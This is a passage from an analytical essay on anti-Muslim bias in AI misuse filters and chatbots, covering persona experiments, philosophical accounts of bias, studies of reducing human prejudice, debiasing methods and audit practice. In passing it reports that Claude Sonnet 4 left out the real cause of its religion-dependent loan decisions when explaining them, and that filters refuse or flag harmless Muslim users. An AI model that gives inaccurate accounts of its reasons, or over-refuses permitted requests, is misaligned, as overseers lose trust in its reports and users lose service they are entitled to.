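A model's preferences can also change without any training. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, how far it agreed with six statements typical of Republicans and six typical of Democrats. They asked about each statement 100 times, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). In some versions, the prompt first told the model that it was a Republican or a Democrat and described that party's view of government:

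| Identity in the prompt | Agreement with Republican statements | Agreement with Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |

The Republican identity reversed both of the model's leanings, moving it further away from Democratic statements (2.97 points) than towards Republican ones (2.43 points). *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a bigger imbalance. The researchers told three models, in six languages, to value either individualism or collectivism. On average, the models moved about three times as far away from the opposing values as towards the assigned ones.

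Both papers call the move away from the other side's values "outgroup bias", which probably claims too much. One of the Democratic statements supports adoption by same-sex couples. A model told to answer as a Republican may reject it because it predicts that a Republican would, and rejecting a value isn't the same as disliking the people who hold it. The imbalance can also depend on where the model starts. When told to answer as a Democrat, GPT-4o could raise its agreement with Democratic statements by at most 0.57 points, because it already agreed with them strongly.

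Even so, a bias that one sentence can reverse is unlike most human prejudice. A man who distrusts Muslims at work will usually still distrust them at home. If he plays someone who admires them on stage, his own opinion will probably return afterwards. Similarly, GPT-4o leaned towards Democratic statements by default, both when it had no assigned identity and when the prompt called it a human or a political independent. That default is a better candidate for an attitude than anything it said as a Republican, because it is more stable.

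The difference between a permanent bias and one that depends on a chatbot's instructions may not matter to someone whom a filter flags. Operators often give a chatbot the same hidden instructions for every user, so either kind of bias will look permanent to users. The difference matters more to the operator, who might create or remove a disparity by changing one sentence of the instructions. The results of a fairness test also apply only to the instructions used in it.

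### A pattern that people and programs can share

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias* (2021), argues that people and programs can literally share a bias. She imagines a program that predicts whether somebody is good with computers. For each new person, it finds the five people closest in age in its training examples and goes with the majority. If most of the older people in those examples struggled with computers, the program will label a new older person "bad with computers". The stereotype comes from an ordinary calculation on those examples, even though nobody wrote a rule about older people and the program doesn't store one.

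Johnson thinks the same thing can happen in a person. One academic helps an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video call because he believes that old people are bad with computers. Another helps Jan too, but sincerely believes that age makes no difference. She may have an unconscious belief that contradicts what she says. Or she may have no such belief and be judging Jan by Jan's resemblance to people she has met before, in which case her bias works much like the program's.

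Removing the group's name often fails because a program can use proxies for it. If Johnson's imaginary program can't use age, it can use how much people trust Fox News, whose viewers are mostly older. A filter that can't use the word "Muslim" may rely on names or places. Johnson argues that discouraging such proxies can make judgements less accurate, because they carry information about the world as it is, including the effects of past discrimination.

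In *Varieties of Bias* (2024), Johnson compares three evaluators who reject Mary, an applicant to study mathematics. Mr T has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thinking. Ms O believes in equality but feels, for reasons she can't defend, that Mary is unsuitable. MatGPT is a program trained on the records of past students, most of them men. All three go from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she doesn't belong on the course, and on Johnson's account this shared function makes them biased.

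One objection is that the account includes too much. Johnson counts as a bias any assumption that helps select among conclusions the evidence allows, including the visual system's assumption that light comes from above. A filter may therefore share a bias with an Islamophobe, but in this broad sense the visual system shares one with both. Johnson accepts this and says a further theory has to explain which biases are bad.

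Thomas Kelly, unlike Johnson, defines bias as something bad, a systematic departure from a genuine norm. A filter that flags harmless requests ten times as often when they mention Muslims departs from any reasonable norm of treating similar requests alike, so it is biased on Kelly's account. It is also biased on Johnson's if it predicts harm because the requests mention Muslims. Neither account requires an attitude, so a filter can be literally biased on both, but they leave open whether it is prejudiced.

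Dispositional accounts come closer to answering that. They treat an attitude as a set of tendencies to act, feel and think in certain ways, whatever produces them. Someone who fears Muslims tends to avoid them, suspect them, vote against mosques and feel uneasy on a train. A misuse classifier may have only one of these tendencies, suspicion. *Understanding implicit bias* adds that how we attribute attitudes to people partly determines what it means to have one. When we call somebody prejudiced, we usually expect them to explain themselves or try to change, and it makes little sense to expect that of a classifier. On this version of the dispositional account, the case that a classifier has an attitude is weak.

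### Small classifiers and chatbots

The case for saying that a model holds an attitude is less weak for a chatbot than for a small classifier, which only turns text into a score. A chatbot can give opinions about Muslims, advise on whether to hire one, guess why a user wants something and revise its guess when it learns more. In the whistleblower study, the Gemma model seldom mentioned malice until the story gave it a reason to. Its answers therefore respond to reasons in a limited way, but the experiment does not show that it felt or wanted anything.

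*Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes how a model may reject the claim that men are better leaders when asked directly, yet prefer men when choosing candidates for leadership. The paper compares this with people who believe in equality but act on stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that developers trained the model to reject offensive claims without changing how it ranks candidates. The two answers would then come from different parts of its training, and the model would hold no sincere belief that its ranking contradicts.

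The sceptical view therefore seems right about small classifiers but less certain about chatbots. This also affects how we can test them. Asking a classifier why it flagged someone is pointless, while a chatbot will answer but may leave out the real cause, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in most of the loan decisions that changed with the applicant's religion.

### An attitude held by institutions

Other writers think it is a mistake to look for an attitude inside the model, because the prejudice belongs to the society and organisations that produced the model. This idea is older than language models. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the philosopher Langdon Winner with challenging, in the 1970s and 1980s, the belief that technology is a neutral tool.

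In writing about Muslims, the idea often draws on Edward Said's concept of Orientalism, a Western tradition of portraying the East as backward and threatening. *Islam, violence and the ‘four dogmas of Orientalism’* (2023) lists the contrasts that tradition depends on, including "us versus them" and "humanity versus barbarity". In *Algorithmic Orientalism*, Dahman and Saou (2025) argue that AI systems have absorbed these colonial stereotypes from their data, and that the industry's incentives and customs keep them there. They want AI systems audited for religious bias, openness about where training data on religion comes from, and Muslims to have real influence on the bodies that oversee AI.

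*Absent Intelligence*, by the artist and researcher Nouf Aljowaysir, describes how imperial powers and their agents produced much of the historical visual record of the Arab world, which AI developers have since used as training data. A model trained on those pictures could learn an outsider's view of Arabs even if everyone at the company that built it respected them.

Dahman and Saou offer little evidence of their own. They ran no tests and are inconsistent in how they report GPT-3's violent responses about Muslims. They also call AI systems "active agents" in their conclusion, which fits poorly with the argument that the bias comes from institutions.

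Meta's moderation is better evidence for this position. People, not models, made the rule about "shaheed", lowered the threshold for Palestinian comments and blocked the al-Aqsa hashtag. Someone who studied only Meta's classifiers would have missed these decisions.

But this view doesn't easily account for errors that nobody chose. BSR found no hostility behind the hashtag mistake, so it is hard to say that Meta held an attitude. Data doesn't hold attitudes either, although many of the people who wrote it did. A model also keeps what it learned in training when another organization uses it. If a charity downloads an open model to screen messages, the charity may wrongly flag Muslims even though it doesn't share the developer's incentives and hasn't seen the training data. So even if only people held the attitude, a model can spread its effects to places where nobody holds it.

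### Where the views predict different things

These views would matter less if they all predicted the same mistakes. A human-like attitude and learned statistics should come apart in at least four tests:

| Test | If the filter had an attitude like a person's | If it only carried statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it to judge Muslims on something unrelated to danger, such as competence | The bad opinion spreads | It spreads only where the training data links Muslims with that quality too |
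| Tell it about a threat, such as a recent attack | Suspicion of unconnected Muslims grows | A fixed classifier gives the same message the same score |
| Retrain it on many harmless messages from Muslims | It discounts them as exceptions | The error shrinks as the link in the data weakens |
| Reverse the pattern in the training data | The error changes slowly or partly | The error reverses |

Hu and colleagues' partisan training came close to the reversal test. The same model learned to insult either Democrats or Trump supporters, depending on whose posts it was trained on, as the statistical view predicts. A stricter test would take a model that already flags Muslims too often and train it on data in which text mentioning Muslims is more likely to be harmless than other text. Hu and colleagues also removed hostile sentences from the training data, which neutralises the pattern but does not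 reverse it.

The bias in that experiment fell when the data changed, which also suggests that counter-examples can reduce it. A filter in use may keep making the same error simply because its weights usually stay fixed between rounds of training. To find out whether counter-examples would correct the error, a researcher has to retrain the filter with them and see whether the error persists.

GPT models associated Muslim-sounding names with violence, yet GPT-3.5 approved loans for Muslim applicants slightly more often in most comparisons. This hints that the association did not spread to lending decisions, whereas a person who feared Muslims might well have trusted them less with money too. Lower approval rates would have been harder to interpret, because a model could have learned the stereotypes of Muslims as dangerous and as bad borrowers separately from its training data.

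The evidence on perceived threat is mostly about people, such as the Meta managers who lowered the thresholds after 7 October 2023. A chatbot can react to news in its prompt. A researcher could put a report of an attack before an unrelated question from a Muslim user and compare the answer with one after a report of a flood. A more suspicious answer after the attack report would resemble collective blame. But a model that predicts how people write after attacks might respond the same way without feeling threatened, so this test alone couldn't show whether the model holds an attitude.

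The other two positions also imply predictions. If Johnson is right, a filter should keep making the same error after the word "Muslim" is removed, as long as a good proxy remains. If the prejudice belongs to institutions, two companies that use the same model should make different mistakes about Muslims, and a company's mistakes should change when it changes its rules or threshold. All of these predictions can be true of the same filter because they concern different causes.

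### Who answers for the harm

A customer whose account is frozen can't pay the rent, whether a bigoted clerk or a filter froze it. The clerk's contempt may add an insult, but a filter can do more damage than any clerk because it may screen millions of people.

The lack of an attitude changes who has to answer for the decision. A customer can confront a bank clerk, and the bank can discipline one, but nobody can usefully blame a classifier. Each person behind it may also have an excuse. The people who labelled the examples followed a policy, the engineers used the labels they had, and the bank bought the software from someone else. If blame required hostility, there might be nobody to blame.

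Bias doesn't require hostility in human judges, either. Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* includes a fourth evaluator, Dr R, who avoids learning applicants' gender and rejects Mary because of her low test scores. If women score lower because they get less help preparing for the test, Dr R's method passes that disadvantage on. Although it would be unfair to call Dr R a misogynist, we can still reasonably ask why Dr R relies on the test alone.

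In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that software that predicts reoffending can't be neutral, because values enter into its design. One of her arguments concerns inductive risk, the risk of acting on a conclusion that turns out to be wrong. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Anyone who sets a filter's threshold makes that judgement when they decide how many innocent people it may flag to catch one more offender. The company manager who chose the threshold can be asked to defend it, even if nobody fully understands the model that produced the scores.

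Blame also depends on what people knew. A company can be blamed for never comparing its error rates for different groups, but it has more to explain if it found a gap and left the filter unchanged. According to the Wall Street Journal, Meta's managers set their lowest threshold for the Palestinian territories about a year after BSR's warning about Palestinian Arabic. Whether or not any of them disliked Palestinians, they should be able to explain why they acted on lower scores in the place where the classifier was probably less accurate.

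## What corrects the error in people and in filters

A company whose filter flags harmless Muslims too often will want to know how to fix it, and what works also helps show how similar the filter's error is to people's. If both errors have the same cause, a remedy that works on people should have a counterpart that works on filters. Finding one would be fairly weak evidence of a shared cause, since one remedy can help with problems that have different causes. A clear mismatch would be stronger evidence that the causes differ.

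### Pointing out an inconsistency

After measuring how far Americans blamed "Muslims in general" for the Paris attacks, Bruneau and colleagues looked for ways to reduce that blame. They started with eight short videos that other people had made for the public. They randomly assigned 1,765 non-Muslim Americans to watch one of these, a video hostile to Islam, or nothing. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible Muslims in general were for a recent attack on Brussels Airport:

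| What participants watched | Average blame |
|---|---|
| Hostile interview calling Muslims violent and backward | 40.1 |
| Talk and photographs about varied Muslim communities | 30.9 |
| An imam and his wife on their loving marriage | 30.5 |
| Nothing | 29.8 |
| People condemning "Quran" passages that came from the Bible | 29.6 |
| Interview objecting to judging all Muslims by one country | 28.0 |
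| Satire of biased news coverage | 28.0 |
| Interview about polls in which Muslims viewed Americans favourably | 23.4 |
| Americans being kind to Muslims | 23.1 |
| Interview pointing out that people don't blame all Christians for Christian extremists | 20.7 |

Of the eight, only the video about Christian extremists lowered blame significantly compared with watching nothing. The two groups' averages were 0.29 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 0.29). With so many comparisons, one video could easily appear to work by chance, but a second experiment with 582 people gave almost the same result (d = 0.31). A separate group asked to predict the video's effect expected none.

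A video can work for many reasons, including a likeable speaker, so Bruneau and colleagues designed an exercise around the inconsistency alone. Participants rated how responsible they themselves were, and how responsible white Americans were, for murders by white killers who had cited their white identity as a motive, such as Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in 2015. They then rated how responsible individual Muslims, such as a bank teller in Jordan, were for the Brussels attack, and finally how responsible Muslims in general were for the Paris attacks. Blame averaged 17.8 after the exercise and 35.5 without it (d = 0.47). A slightly different version, which also asked about Christians and the Ku Klux Klan, lowered blame from 34.1 to 11.7 (d = 0.78).

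Correcting people's facts worked much less well. In another exercise, participants guessed what share of recent terrorist attacks in Europe Muslims had committed. The average guess was 39%, and the researchers then told them the answer was below 2%. Blame afterwards averaged 37.4, slightly above the 35.5 of people who had done no exercise. Bruneau and colleagues suspect that the correction made people defensive, and that the same facts might work if people found them for themselves.

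These experiments also help answer whether blame leads to hostility or only excuses it. People who did the first version of the exercise were less willing to sign anti-Muslim petitions (d = 0.26) and less supportive of anti-Muslim policies (d = 0.23). Because the exercise was assigned at random, existing dislike can't explain the difference. The effects are small, though, and the drop in prejudice in that experiment was not statistically significant.

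*A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims* (Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola, 2020) reports a preregistered study in Spain that followed participants for a year and found that the effects lasted. This suggests that participants were not just keeping their answers consistent for a minute or two. The exercise worked best on people with a strong "preference for consistency", as we would expect if it works because people dislike contradicting themselves.

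*A simple intervention enduringly reduces anti-Muslim sentiment* (Berger, 2019), a university news release, gives average blame of about 10 after the exercise and 40 without it. *Simple "hypocrisy intervention" reduces collective blaming of Muslims for extremism* (Reynolds, 2019) gives 16 and about 44, and describes the difference in blame after a year as only a trend. The immediate effect is large in both accounts, but the evidence that blame itself stays lower is stronger at one month than at a year. That month was also a hard test, because Muslim extremists carried out a major attack in Spain during it.

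Remedies do not usually have lasting effects. *Exploring Different Psychological Processes in a Media Intervention* (Gallardo, Moore-Berg and Hameiri, 2023) compared ten of them among 2,349 Americans. The one that worked was a video of young Muslims laughing at abusive comments about a fire at a Muslim preschool. It made viewers less likely to dehumanize Muslims, but this effect had faded a month later.

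### Showing a group's variety

Two of the failed videos tried to show that Muslims differ from one another. Their failure is surprising if seeing Muslims as alike contributes to the blame. *Increasing perceived variability reduces prejudice and discrimination* (Brauer and Er-rafiy, 2011) reports much better results with the same idea in four experiments in France.

In the first study, 63 students looked for spelling mistakes in a travel journal. One version described "the Moroccans" as a single group, and the other described farmers, working women and older people. Two weeks later, prejudice averaged 9.2 on a scale from 1 to 28 among those who had read about the subgroups, and 13.0 among the rest. The reported averages and spreads imply an effect size (d) of about 0.9, which is very large for one page of reading. But Brauer and Er-rafiy assigned whole classes to each version, and only four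 classes took part, so differences between the classes could account for some of the effect.

The second experiment used groups of three women who believed they were exchanging answers with three Chinese students next door. When the Chinese students' answers varied more, participants kept less of a shared reward for their own group. The effect was again about 0.9, after the researchers removed one group with extreme results.

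In the third, some students waited in a room with a poster of 12 Arab men and women of different ages and occupations, under the slogan "What makes us the same – is that we are all different". Others saw a poster about fruit and vegetables. Later, an Arab woman working for the researchers dropped her bag in front of them. Of those who had seen the faces, 19 of 21 helped her, compared with 13 of the 22 others.

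The poster might have worked just by showing pleasant pictures of Arabs, so in the fourth experiment both main groups saw the same photographs. Some wrote sentences about how the people differed, and others about what they shared. All then judged four job applicants, the best of whom had either a French or an Arab name:

| Before judging the applications | Would interview the best applicant, French name | Would interview the best applicant, Arab name |
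|---|---|---|
| Wrote about differences | 96% | 96% |
| Wrote about similarities | 96% | 64% |
| Did neither | 95% | 67% |

Each percentage comes from only about 20 people. Still, the discrimination disappeared only among those who had thought about differences, and just looking at Arab faces did not remove it.

It isn't clear why the videos failed where these methods worked. Bruneau and colleagues measured prejudice as well as blame, and neither video about Muslims' variety significantly lowered either one. One possible reason is that some of the French students thought they were checking spelling or memorising faces, while the videos were open attempts to persuade, one of them through a confrontational interview. Bruneau and colleagues warn that each video mixed several ingredients, so a video's failure doesn't refute the idea behind it. It is also somewhat unclear how such remedies work.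 *Preventing Religion-Based Hate Crime Victimization Among Youth*, a review, describes a German experiment with a video that reduced prejudice against Muslims. The researchers tested whether the video worked by making Muslims seem more varied, but according to the review, it worked by making groups seem more able to change and making viewers less anxious.

### Rebalancing the training data

The closest equivalent for a filter is to train it on more kinds of harmless text about the group. In the worked example, "Muslim" appeared in 12% of the harmful comments and multiplied a comment's odds of being harmful by 13.5. If the company adds 1,000 harmless comments that contain the word, the word will appear in 1,080 of 10,000 harmless comments, or 10.8%, and the multiplier will fall to 12 / 10.8, or about 1.1. The harmless sentence that scored 42% will then score about 5.5%, close to the 5% it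 would score without the word.

This causes the filter to miss some harmful comments. A threatening comment whose other words alone would score 50% used to score 93% if it mentioned Muslims, so the filter flagged it. That flag was correct, though partly for a bad reason. The comment now scores 53%, below the threshold of 70%, and gets through. The company could lower the threshold for everybody, but that would flag more harmless comments of every kind.

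The Google researchers who found that a classifier distrusted the word "gay" tried this remedy on it. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to 127,820 labelled comments. They chose passages containing the most skewed identity terms and assumed that they were harmless, which a check of 1,000 confirmed for 99.5%. To measure the result, they put about 50 identity terms into the same sentences and added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate:

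Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|, summed over all terms t

| Classifier | Unevenness in false positives | Unevenness in missed harm | Overall performance (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1 | 36.7 | 0.960 |
| With random Wikipedia passages added | 77.7 | 36.9 | 0.957 |
| With passages containing identity terms added | 52.9 | 30.7 | 0.959 |

Rebalancing removed only 29% of the unevenness in false positives, with almost no loss in overall performance as measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Adding text without the identity terms didn't help. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that a later Google classifier built with these techniques was also less biased than the first version but still biased.

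The invented multiplier of 13.5 is realistic for some words. Dixon and colleagues' counts imply about 13 for "gay", but only about 2 for "muslim". A filter trained on that dataset needed much less correction for "muslim" than for "gay", though one trained on terrorist propaganda would need more for "muslim".

The kind of text added to a filter's training data matters as well as the amount. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) found that a toxicity classifier already classified some neutral discussions of sexuality as harmless, and recommended adding examples that differ from those. A thousand questions about mosque opening hours would do little to help a filter correctly classify a heated but harmless argument over Islamic law.

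When suitable text is scarce, a company can change how much weight each existing example gets in training. In the worked example, 60% of comments that mention Muslims are harmful, against 10% of all comments. Giving each harmless mention a weight of 2.25 and each harmful one a weight of one-sixth lowers the 60% to 10%. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that similar reweighting reduced bias about as well as changing the data did. However, the filter then learns much less from the 120 harmful comments, some of which may contain threats that appear nowhere else.

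### Changing what training rewards

Ordinary training lowers a filter's average error, which can be low even when the filter does badly on a small group. Only 80 of the 10,000 original comments were harmless and mentioned Muslims. A filter that got all 80 wrong and everything else right would be 99.2% accurate.

In 2020 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied a method that trains for the worst-off group instead, called group distributionally robust optimisation. It chooses the model's weights θ to

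minimise, over θ, the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)

The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The example would have four groups, harmful and harmless comments with and without the word "Muslim". If the 80 harmless comments that contain the word have the highest loss, training concentrates on them until another group has a higher loss.

This often fails in large models, because they can memorise every training example. All four groups then have almost no loss in training, so the method has nothing to correct, even though the model still does badly on new comments from the small group. Sagawa and colleagues found that they had to limit memorisation, for instance by stopping training early. With such limits, accuracy for the worst-off group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high. How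 many more harmful comments the filter misses depends on how the company defines the groups. If harmful comments about Muslims form a group of their own, training can't give up accuracy on them to improve accuracy on the harmless ones.

Another approach penalizes a model during training when its error rates differ between groups. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) uses the example of a comment filter that should be no more likely to remove one group's safe comments than another's. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) reports a much smaller gap in false positive rates after training with a penalty. A small gap isn't enough by itself, because a filter that flags 0.1% of one group's harmless messages and 0.4% of another's could close the gap by flagging 0.4% of everyone's.

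Matched-pair training applies the same idea to single sentences. For each training text x, the company makes a copy x′ that names a different group, and training minimises

loss + λ |score(x) − score(x′)|

where λ sets how much a difference in scores matters. In a similar spirit, *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) trained a toxicity classifier so that sentences such as "Hug" followed by a group's name would score alike whichever group they named. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes a related penalty for a language model that paid too much attention to identity terms and too little to the words around them.

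Treating groups alike can also hide real abuse. Leaving a pig's head outside a mosque is a familiar way to threaten Muslims, while leaving one outside a church is mostly strange. A filter that must give descriptions of both acts the same score will either miss the threat or flag something that is only odd. The penalty for unequal scores is safer in misuse filters that consider who is asking, because the purpose of a question about sending money abroad rarely depends on the user's religion.

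### Hiding the group or giving it its own threshold

If a filter receives a user's religion as a separate field, the company can delete the field. The filter should miss little extra harm as a result, because religion is such a weak predictor of what one person intends. But other data can still reveal the group, and removing only part of that information can increase bias. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) tested this on 397,340 short biographies. A standard method for removing gender from the numbers that represent words made the bias worse, because it left a cleaner signal of gender for the classifier to use. A modified method that aimed to remove gender completely improved fairness and kept accuracy high.

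Deleting the religion field may be enough to avoid direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of their religion, but it isn't a defence against indirect discrimination. A company that has deleted all information about religion will also find it harder to discover that its filter puts Muslims at a disadvantage.

A company could instead keep the scores and use a higher threshold for the group that gets too many false flags. In the earlier bell-curve example, one group's harmless messages scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than other people's, so the filter flagged 0.4% of them instead of 0.1%. Raising that group's threshold by 0.44 standard deviations removes the gap. If the group's harmful messages also score 0.44 too high, the filter will still catch the same share of them as it does of everyone else's. If they don't, and the filter had been catching 90% of them,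 it will now catch only 80%. The company can't tell which will happen without testing the filter on harmful messages from that group.

Separate thresholds face the clearest legal limits. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores in employment tests because of religion or race. That rule doesn't cover chatbots, but a bank or employer in Britain that gave Muslims a more lenient threshold could be directly discriminating against everyone else, and good intentions are generally no defence. European data protection law also restricts the use of information about religious belief, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Worst-group and matched-pair training are easier to defend because they need group labels only during training, and users never have to be asked their religion.

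There is a security problem as well. If claiming to be Muslim raised the threshold, people planning harm would soon learn to claim it.

### Where the remedies match

Showing people how varied a group is resembles rebalancing a filter's training data, because both make group membership a weaker basis for judging any one person. Brauer and Er-rafiy expect that showing a group's variety would also weaken favourable feelings, such as those about firefighters. Rebalancing would likewise reduce the influence of a word that wrongly made text look safe.

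But a filter needs many more examples than people do. A poster of 12 people changed how students treated a stranger, while adding 12 harmless comments to the worked example would lower the multiplier only from 13.5 to about 11.8. The students already knew that Arabs have different jobs and hobbies, and the poster probably reminded them of it, but a word-counting filter has no such knowledge to draw on.

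Bruneau and colleagues' participants overestimated Muslims' share of terrorism by a factor of about 20, and correcting that estimate didn't reduce how much they blamed Muslims. In contrast, correcting the numbers is enough to fix a filter that counts words.

The inconsistency exercise is the hardest correction to match in a filter. It gave participants almost no new information about Muslims, yet it at least halved their blame, and it worked best on people who dislike contradicting themselves. A plain classifier can score a Muslim and a Christian inconsistently forever because nothing pushes it to change. Matched-pair training does force it to be consistent, but engineers have to require that consistency and retrain the filter to enforce it. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* (Alam and Gill, 2026) describes blame as a hostile attitude that typically includes emotions such as anger. If that is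 right, the exercise may work on something that a classifier doesn't have. This difference is fairly strong evidence that collective blame in people and excess flags in a plain classifier have different causes.

An employer can remove names from job applications before a person or a program reads them. Neither can then react to the names, whatever would have caused the reaction, so hiding the group doesn't help to identify the cause.

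### Instructions for chatbots

A chatbot can be told to treat groups consistently. "Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models" tested another correction, which was to put a flattering sentence about Muslims before the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a", which GPT-3 often completed with violence. The most effective adjectives cut violent endings from 66% to 20%, which was still more than for other religious groups.

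In 2025 Bushra Asseri and colleagues reviewed research on using prompts to reduce bias against Arabs and Muslims, and found only eight studies, published between 2021 and 2024. The techniques included asking the model to take a cultural perspective, giving it positive associations, and having it criticise its own answers. Multi-step procedures worked best, reducing bias by up to 87.7%, but results varied widely between studies and kinds of bias. These percentages also don't measure how many harmless users a chatbot would stop refusing, because a model can write kinder stories about Muslims and still refuse Muslim users as often as before.

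Instructions have helped less in newer tests. Adding a definition to the prompt did little to close the gaps in Wang and Song's test and only partly stopped GPT-5.6 Terra from flagging too many Arabic comments.

A closer copy of the human exercise would have a chatbot judge an ambiguous request from a Christian before judging the same request from a Muslim. If it then rated the Muslim's request as less suspicious than it otherwise would, the result would resemble the one in Spain, though the model might only be repeating its previous answer. A researcher could check by reversing the order, since a model that was repeating itself would then rate the Christian's request as more suspicious. Any improvement would probably disappear in a new conversation unless the operator kept the exercise in the instructions, whereas the Spanish participants needed it only once.

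### What an audit should report

An audit of a misuse filter should first state what the filter scores, which threshold the company uses, and what happens to a user when a score exceeds it. It should then report separate false positive rates for messages that mention a group, for users who state an identity, and for different names and languages, along with the number of cases behind each rate. If the true rates for two groups are 0.1% and 0.4%, 1,000 harmless messages from each would produce about one flag and four flags, too few to establish a difference. With 10,000 messages from each, the auditor would expect about 10 and 40 flags, which is enough to establish one.

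The auditor should explain where those messages came from. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* warns that the choice of test data gives a company a lot of leeway in calculating a gap between groups. An audit needs real traffic to show what users experience and matched pairs to show whether the group itself changed the score. For the pairs, the auditor should count separately how often the filter flagged only the Muslim version and how often it flagged only the other one. Test accounts and volunteers can supply the identities, so the company needn't ask its customers about their religion.

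For each group, companies should report the share of harmful messages a filter misses alongside its false positive rate. Otherwise, a company could improve its figures by switching the filter off. Companies should also report how well the filter separates harmful from harmless messages, both within each group and across groups. Dixon and colleagues show why with an imaginary filter that gives higher scores to any comment containing the word "short". Its AUC, a measure of that separation, is 0.93 for comments about short people, the same as for comments about tall or average people. When all the comments are mixed together, the AUC falls to 0.79, because some harmless comments about short people score higher than harmful comments about the others. That filter needs its scores corrected, while one with a low AUC within a single group, as with Moroccan Arabic, needs better training examples.

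A user may send thousands of messages, so as well as rates per message, the company should report how many harmless accounts in each group it restricted over a year, how many appealed and how many it restored. It should also disclose whether it keeps the results of checks that found nothing wrong, since discarding them can start a feedback loop. A log of each threshold change, the places affected, the reason and the manager who approved it would have made Meta's decisions after 7 October much easier to examine. The auditor should repeat the tests whenever the company changes the model, the threshold or the instructions.
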